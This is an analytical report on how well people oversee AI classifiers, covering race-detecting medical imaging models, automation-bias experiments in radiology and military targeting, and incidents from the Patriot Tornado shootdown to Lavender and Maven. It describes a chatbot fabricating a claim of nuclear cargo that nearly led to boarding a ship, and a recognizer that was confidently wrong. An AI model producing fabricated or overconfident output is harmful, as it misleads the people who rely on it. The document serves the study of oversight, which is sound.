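A patient's age is in the medical file, so a suspicious doctor could compare a model's estimates for older and younger patients. But doctors don't know how to look for a patient's race in a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race using only X-rays and other scans, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible.

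The team measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from the group in question than to a random patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray models worked nearly as well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

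The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using:

- They predicted race from body mass index alone (AUC 0.55), from the patients' diagnoses (at most 0.61), and from age, sex, disease and build together (at most 0.65). None came close to the X-ray models.
- They removed the brightness differences that show bone density. The AUC for identifying Black patients stayed at about 0.95.
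- They filtered out the broad shapes in the X-rays until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. The models still performed well.
- They covered the areas that saliency maps had marked. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. In most cases, a model that saw only one ninth of the picture did almost as well as one that saw all of it.

The information seems to be spread over the whole picture, so a saliency map can't locate it, and the team never identified it. This may not be true of every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that models predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Those predictions did not carry over well between hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

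Suppose a diagnostic model uses such an imperceptible feature alongside visible signs of disease. On one X-ray, a faint shadow adds 0.4 to the score for "disease" and the imperceptible feature subtracts 0.6. The total is −0.2, so the model outputs "healthy". A radiologist checking this label can see only the shadow. If she considers it harmless, she will accept the label, although the shadow alone would have made the model output "disease". If she thinks it is a sign of disease, she can overrule the model, but she cannot tell from the picture whether the model gives faint shadows too little weight in all patients or only in some. She learns even less when the label is right, because the picture looks the same whether or not the model used the hidden feature.

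The fault becomes visible only when somebody counts errors over many patients. If a model misses 10 of 100 sick patients in one group and 20 of 100 in another, each missed case may look like an ordinary oversight. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend audits that compare a model's performance by race, sex and age. Such an audit would show which patients the model fails, but not which pattern in the image is responsible.

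Their experiments did not show that any diagnostic model makes errors in this way. They cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often, and argue that the models' ability to recognize race could explain part of this gap.

### Radiologists following wrong advice

Radiologists can correct a model only if they judge the image for themselves, and automation bias can stop them from doing so. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. They also saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct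 ratings dropped from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Studies of actual software have found a weaker effect that also depends on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. On half of the scans, the program had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm. Without the program, inexperienced radiologists were certain in 63% of their ratings that these vessels were healthy. With it, they were certain in only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Very experienced radiologists were certain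 in 63% of their ratings both times. Each group had only three members, too few to measure exactly how much experience protects people.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) also found that wrong advice harmed beginners more, lowering accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI raised the readers' AUC from 0.69 to 0.90, but they followed it 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm. Some of them would probably have made the same mistakes alone, so these percentages overstate the readers' bias toward following the AI.

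Other studies found radiologists more willing to disagree with a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms from 220 women. An AI had done some of the first readings, and other radiologists had done the rest. For equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had done them, mainly because the four radiologists dismissed more of the AI's false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

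Two experts later examined the AI's 304 false alarms. In all but 23, they could see something that the AI might have mistaken for cancer, such as a calcium deposit or a patch of dense tissue. Most of these errors were therefore at least partly humanlike. The second readers corrected 63% of false alarms caused by large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those caused by benign masses. In screening, people seem to miss mostly the errors that look reasonable.

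Radiologists also have good reason to trust themselves in some disagreements. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) found that when at least five of seven radiologists contradicted an AI about a fracture, the radiologists were right 76 times out of 86. This count excludes AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But people can be influenced by advice without realizing it, so a survey can't rule out automation bias.

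The best evidence from everyday practice is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists before and after their hospitals introduced an AI program. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged in its first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It's impossible to tell which from the records, because only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days, and a clot could have dissolved by then. Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

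Doctors sometimes follow an AI even when they recognize its error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors in training saw misleading AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they put the image in the right category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel obliged to follow up an aneurysm flagged by the AI even if they doubted it was there, because they might otherwise face legal trouble.

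### What carries over to military image analysis

Military analysts who check a classifier's labels on drone or satellite pictures are also trained experts. The medical studies suggest that experience should help them resist wrong advice but may not help them notice tampering. Expertise can also narrow what people see. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. An analyst searching for missile launchers could overlook something equally visible.

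Medical and military images are often hard to interpret. A vehicle under a camouflage net may be as ambiguous as a shadow on a mammogram, and even trained people read the output of some military sensors poorly. Supervisors then have little evidence of their own to check the label against, and they can accept a plausible error as easily as a doctor can accept a benign mass marked as cancer.

A good classifier's errors are also rare in both fields, much rarer than in most of these experiments. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before getting wrong advice in 12 of the next 40 cases. An analyst may see hundreds of correct labels before the first wrong one, and could be less alert by then.

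However, doctors usually have more time than analysts, who may have to decide before a vehicle drives away or a missile arrives. The radiologists in the aneurysm study took more than two minutes per scan on average, even with the AI's help. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the average time from ordering a lung scan to the diagnosis was 3.6 hours. Doctors who are unsure can often ask a colleague or order another test.

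Doctors also have better ways than military analysts to find out later who was right. Sossavi and colleagues could count the AI's errors because biopsies had confirmed every cancer and two years of follow-up had confirmed that the other women were healthy. After an air strike, nobody may be able to inspect the wreckage, and a vehicle that an analyst decided to spare may never be seen again. Analysts therefore have fewer chances to learn when a classifier is unreliable. Their organization would also struggle to run an audit that can reveal reliance on an imperceptible feature, because such an audit needs many labels that someone has confirmed as right or wrong.

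## Simulated targeting with an adviser that is sometimes wrong

In a simulated attack, unlike many real ones, researchers know whether the target was hostile, so they can count how often people follow bad advice. Several experiments have done this with military targets. In all of them, the researchers assigned the wrong advice themselves, regardless of what the picture showed, instead of using a classifier. The results therefore show how people react when a machine contradicts them, but not whether they would notice a real classifier's mistakes.

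### Friendly and hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They averaged 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing.

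Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. Some features were partly hidden in the first five rounds, and one was completely hidden in the last five. After answering, participants usually read that a team member had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could then keep or change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Half of the advice was wrong. In one of the nine versions of a round, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

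Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of it increases. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it. Those who know a little might overestimate their understanding, an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, and trust AI too much. Those who know a lot would be aware of its limits. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed their answer after reading the AI's advice.

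| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as following news about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI products | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but it includes every change of answer, even those that corrected a mistake. A low rate among the most knowledgeable people could mean that they spotted bad advice, or that they stubbornly ignored good advice too.

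Another result favours the first reading. Among participants who did badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The study tested a single military task, with no civilian task for comparison, and its participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn thought that using the public mattered little, because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and they saw no reason to expect junior personnel to do it differently from the participants.

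### West Point cadets on the same task

A later study makes that assumption look doubtful. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison of right and wrong advice used only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

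The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures are low partly because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not have led anyone to a wrong answer. For the cadets, the study reports 516 trials with AI advice, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine versions.

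Leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles both figures. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 870 trials with wrong advice, also adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, and estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Even these percentages include people who had made the same mistake as the AI before reading its advice, and so had no right answer to give up. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, dividing its percentage by its practice score gives a rough estimate of how often wrong advice led people who had a right answer to give it up.

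| Switches to a wrong answer as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice and a right first answer (estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But these figures seem to count everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, including people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

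The cadets received right advice in about 258 trials and kept their answer in 229. At 77% accuracy, they would already have had the right answer in about 199 of these, so they would have rejected a correction in only about 30. That is still around half of the corrections they needed, so the cadets may well have been too stubborn, but the 44.4% figure doesn't show how stubborn they were. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their first answer.

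The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better established, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, which might also explain the difference. The model adjusted for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill.

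The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people, while the cadets took part in 2025. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points.

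AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice either. This is a reason for caution about the earlier curve, but it does not refute it, because the statistical model allowed only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. Such trust would be sensible in a real unit, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A supervisor who relies on a system's test record could be misled in the same way if the tests did not resemble field conditions.

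### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred to the adviser far more often in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants controlled a simulated drone that visited 12 sites. In each round, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

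A robot then gave its opinion. It agreed with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been correct. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. To make participants take the decisions seriously, the team showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

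| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answers.

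If participants' first answers in the first experiment were as accurate in the contested rounds as overall, the averages imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they must have remembered something about the symbol. The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that people gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. This contradicts the team's own analysis, so first answers in those contested rounds were probably not 65% accurate, as the calculation assumes.

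The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, people reversed 67.9% of the answers that an animated humanoid disagreed with, and 65.1% when the machine displayed its verdict in a text box. A plain label on a screen could therefore sway a supervisor almost as easily as a humanoid could.

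Participants were somewhat more willing to change their answer from "enemy" to "civilian" on the adviser's advice than from "civilian" to "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to mislead into harming someone than into holding back. This would give civilians some protection when the adviser wrongly labels them as enemies, but not if the supervisor never questions a label that looks correct.

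### When giving way makes sense

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and the robot certainly didn't deserve the trust it got. But it can be reasonable to give way to an adviser when one is unsure. Suppose a person is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, there are two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

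$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q)}$$

When the two disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right than wrong whenever its accuracy, q, is higher than the person's, p, so people should switch if they believe the adviser is more accurate than they are. The robot was right half the time, so it would have been right in only 28% of its disagreements with a participant who was right 72% of the time.

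But the participants knew neither number. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9. Given these beliefs, changing their answers made sense. Their mistake was believing, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task.

The formula also shows why stubbornness looks better in these experiments than it would in practice. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should usually ignore an adviser who is right half the time, because the adviser is right in only 23% of their disagreements. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 73%, and the cadet should usually defer unless the picture leaves little doubt. A group that does well when the advice is random may have good judgement or may dislike changing its mind, and only a test with a mostly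 accurate adviser would distinguish the two.

### Checking advice against the picture

The obvious difference between the tasks is that an aircraft's wings and tail show whose it is, while a photograph of a building without its symbol doesn't. People may be more likely to resist wrong advice when they can check it. Consistent with this, cadets abandoned a right answer after wrong advice about 11% of the time and civilians about 35%, compared with about 53% in the first robot experiment.

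But the experiments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. The robot spoke, watched the screen and repeated its objection before the missile decision, whereas the aircraft adviser supplied a line of text. Checking the advice in the aircraft task was also harder than it sounds. The sample advice screen that Kahn and colleagues published shows the advice, the participant's first answer and the two options, but apparently no aircraft, so participants may have been checking the advice against their memory of an aircraft they had just seen.

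A fairer test compares the easier and harder aircraft rounds, since people could not verify the answer when a feature was completely hidden. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, participants who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and tiredness could explain some of it because the harder rounds always came last.

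*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting soldiers on patrol. They decided whether to shoot while watching clips of about 20 seconds in which someone approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels like those of an image classifier, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The first 54 participants saw clear video, and the other 27 saw a darker, blurred version.

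| Label on the video | Right decisions, clear video | Right decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The labels had no significant effect in either version. Only 27 people watched the blurred video, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect there. However, these participants said that wrong labels had harmed their decisions in 45.2% of cases, compared with 34.2% for clear video.

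This supports the idea that people trust their own eyes when they have a picture, but it also shows that doing so can lead to mistakes. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. In the series of clips that included it, the team's model put the chance of a correct decision on clear video at 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when they held the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistaken shootings, but they did not significantly improve decisions in that series. Participants also remained confident when they were wrong, and those who watched the blurred video were more confident than those who watched the clear one.

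Confidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as the ability to check. In the first robot experiment, initial confidence averaged 66 out of 100 among people who kept their answer and 49 among those who changed it. A clear picture usually makes people both confident and right, which is why checking appears to protect them. When a picture is misleading, they can be just as confident and reject a label that would have corrected them.

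People who can check an adviser's answers can also learn how reliable it is. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake, even when its later labels were right. The robot's partners could never catch it in a mistake, so they had no such reason to trust it less. This may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. It also makes an unreliable system more dangerous when its errors are hard to see, because people have no reason to stop trusting it. Conversely, one glaring error, such as a turtle labelled "rifle", could lead a supervisor to ignore many correct labels afterwards.

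### Soldiers who prefer a human source

The largest experiment with military personnel, *Black Box Warfare (2026)*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed algorithm aversion (distrust of machines) instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

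Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that soldiers will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, but warns against relying on a single study with clear limitations.

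These results compare recommendations by their source, not by whether they were correct. A soldier who approves fewer strikes when an AI recommends them may be rejecting more wrong targets, more right ones, or both, so the comparison cannot show whether this caution improves decisions. The effect of the extra information cannot show this either, because explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong labels.

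The finding also contradicts the robot experiments less directly than it seems to. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, and their participants might have given way to one just as often. The aircraft task did compare the two, and cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a human analyst. Distrust of machines may depend on the stakes, since the aircraft task involved no decision to kill anyone.

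### What randomly assigned errors leave out

The wrong advice in these experiments was random and wasn't caused by anything in the pictures. A classifier's errors do have causes. If it mistakes one type of lorry for a missile launcher, it will probably do so again, and a supervisor who sees this happen several times might work out why. Participants who received random advice had no such pattern to find, so the experiments didn't test diagnosis and can't show whether inhuman errors are easier to reject than humanlike ones.

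The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than a useful classifier would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given military personnel real classifier errors to judge. The Australian experiment comes closest, with labels on moving video, but its researchers wrote the labels themselves. They recommend more realistic tests in which the AI is right 80% of the time, several people move through the scene and participants have less time to decide. Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task did not resemble real military procedures, was not very stressful and did not involve trained personnel.

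The aircraft and robot experiments tested only whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure these errors of omission because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The robot always gave advice. If a system fails to flag a hostile aircraft, its supervisor has no advice to disagree with and may not look at that aircraft at all.

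## Errors in targeting systems in use, from Patriot to Maven

In an experiment, researchers know what the adviser got wrong because they chose the wrong advice themselves. After a real attack, investigators must work out, often from incomplete records, what the machine displayed, how people understood it and how long they had to decide. One of the best-documented cases is more than twenty years old and involved a computer that followed fixed rules.

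### A Tornado classified as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and would therefore have been aimed at the battery itself.

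The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The computer compared each object's flight path and other characteristics with a list of criteria, including the lack of a reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. Its IFF equipment did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

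The Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Anyone who could see the Tornado would have known it was an aircraft, but the crew had only the symbol, like a supervisor who sees a map symbol marked "rifle" and has no photograph of the turtle.

More time or information might have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped too, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the training had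 not focused on recognizing false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF equipment, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules. Investigators could diagnose the misclassification in such detail partly because the computer followed written criteria that they could examine, which a neural network does not have.

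### Rare mistakes among 41,000 flights

In *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's record in the war. Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of these missiles caused damage. But the batteries also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. In a third incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy system.

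The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not a war in which friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Suppose the computer recognized all nine missiles and mistook a share f of the friendly flights for missiles. The share of its missile alarms that were false would be

$$\frac{41{,}000 f}{41{,}000 f + 9}$$

If it made this mistake on one flight in 10,000, about 31% of the alarms would be false. At one in 1,000, the figure would be 82%. A system with either error rate could do very well in tests and still be wrong in many of the cases where its crew had to decide whether to fire.

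The board recommended giving operators more control and better information about the surrounding airspace. It also noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had caused the incidents.

### A correct display and a false alarm

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), examined recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, and found that it had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing and recorded a civilian IFF code. But the crew told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

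The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screens in front of him showed the aircraft's position and course. Its altitude appeared only as a number on smaller displays, so somebody had to compare successive readings to tell whether it was climbing. One operator also reported a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at the flight's departure airport.

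The crew could therefore have recognized their mistake from the displays, although the layout made this harder than necessary. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, but its data contradicted the crew's account. Relying on that data would have prevented the attack, unlike in the Tornado case, where trust in the machine led to the loss of the aircraft.

In a better-known false alarm in 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false, and no attack followed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Petrov as the kind of person people imagine when they call for human control of nuclear weapons. Petrov relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would start, which the display did not provide. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far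 more than the five missiles the system had reported. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov did not know this at the time, so he recognized the error without diagnosing it.

### A recognizer that was confidently wrong

An experimental US Air Force program was much closer to a modern image classifier than any of these systems. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in 2021, in remarks that Patrick Tucker reported for the magazine Defense One. The program looked for surface-to-surface missiles. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle, then data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right only about 25% of the time but signalled about 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data rather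 than the algorithm.

This was a misclassification, and it may have included inhuman errors, since classifiers often fail on objects seen from unusual angles. But Simpson did not say how well people could identify the missiles in the same data. He was also describing an experiment, so no supervisor had to act on the labels.

A supervisor who believed the program's confidence would spend far too little time checking its labels. In the earlier example of a person who would spend five minutes to avoid an error, an error rate of 10% justified checking each label for up to 30 seconds. At this program's real error rate of 75%, the limit would be 3 minutes and 45 seconds.

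Checking a few labels against reliable answers would probably expose the problem. A program that is right 25% of the time will make at least three mistakes in about 90% of random samples of five labels, compared with fewer than 1% for a program that is right 90% of the time. But reliable answers are often unavailable in the field, and a program's accuracy can change when the sensor, angle or landscape changes.

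### Labels on people in Gaza

Reporting on the war in Gaza describes misclassification on a much larger scale. In *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine in 2024, Yuval Abraham described a system that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that a sample check had found about 10% of its labels wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

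Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could reveal that the system had marked a woman, but not that it had mistaken a male police officer or rescue worker for a militant because he communicated in similar ways.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers' account is right, these were classification errors. People could understand the reported causes, such as communication patterns and shared names, but the officers approving targets did not see them.

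### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military then planned to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials discovered that the report was false.

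Schuler (2026) summarizes the accounts of CNN's four sources in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the false claim about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the claim into a standard intelligence report.

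The analyst had the best chance of recognizing the error early, by checking the claim against the intelligence behind it. Commanders received a finished report that was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, so the format did not show that a chatbot had produced the central claim. The officials who stopped the operation had gone back to the underlying intelligence.

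The time the analyst and the commanders had and the reason the officials became suspicious are not public. It is also not known whether the chatbot misread a real document or made up the claim. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately comment.

Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. It may have been, but nobody has reported whether the analyst tried to check the chatbot's answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on conclusions without explaining how uncertain their sources were. Schneider thought AI made it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

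The military caught this error before anyone boarded the ship. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching them, so it's hard to know whether such errors are usually caught in time.

### Project Maven and the strike near Barisha

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone footage, satellite images and other data. Its image classifiers find vehicles, people and other objects. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines their output with other intelligence on one screen. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven contributed to an attack on civilians in 2019.

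On the night of the US raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, three farm workers were driving through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres away. Most US surveillance focused on al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, whom Shabibi calls Barakat, lost his right arm.

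On this account, Maven made no classification error, because the vehicle it detected was there. The commander mistakenly treated the people inside as a threat. The investigation does not establish why, what was on the commander's screen, or how long the decision took. If the screen showed only a detected vehicle, nobody could have told from it that the passengers were on their way home from an olive press.

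Barisha also shows that a correct label can contribute to a wrong attack. Without Maven, the military might not have noticed the vehicle. The commander needed to know who the men were, so checking whether the label "vehicle" was right would not have protected them.

The investigation also looked for broader effects in Somalia, where Maven's image classifiers arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the Intercept article:

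| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The total more than tripled mainly because there were many more strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. These figures therefore can't show whether the classifiers made more mistakes than people, or whether supervisors missed them. They also don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians.

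### The school in Minab

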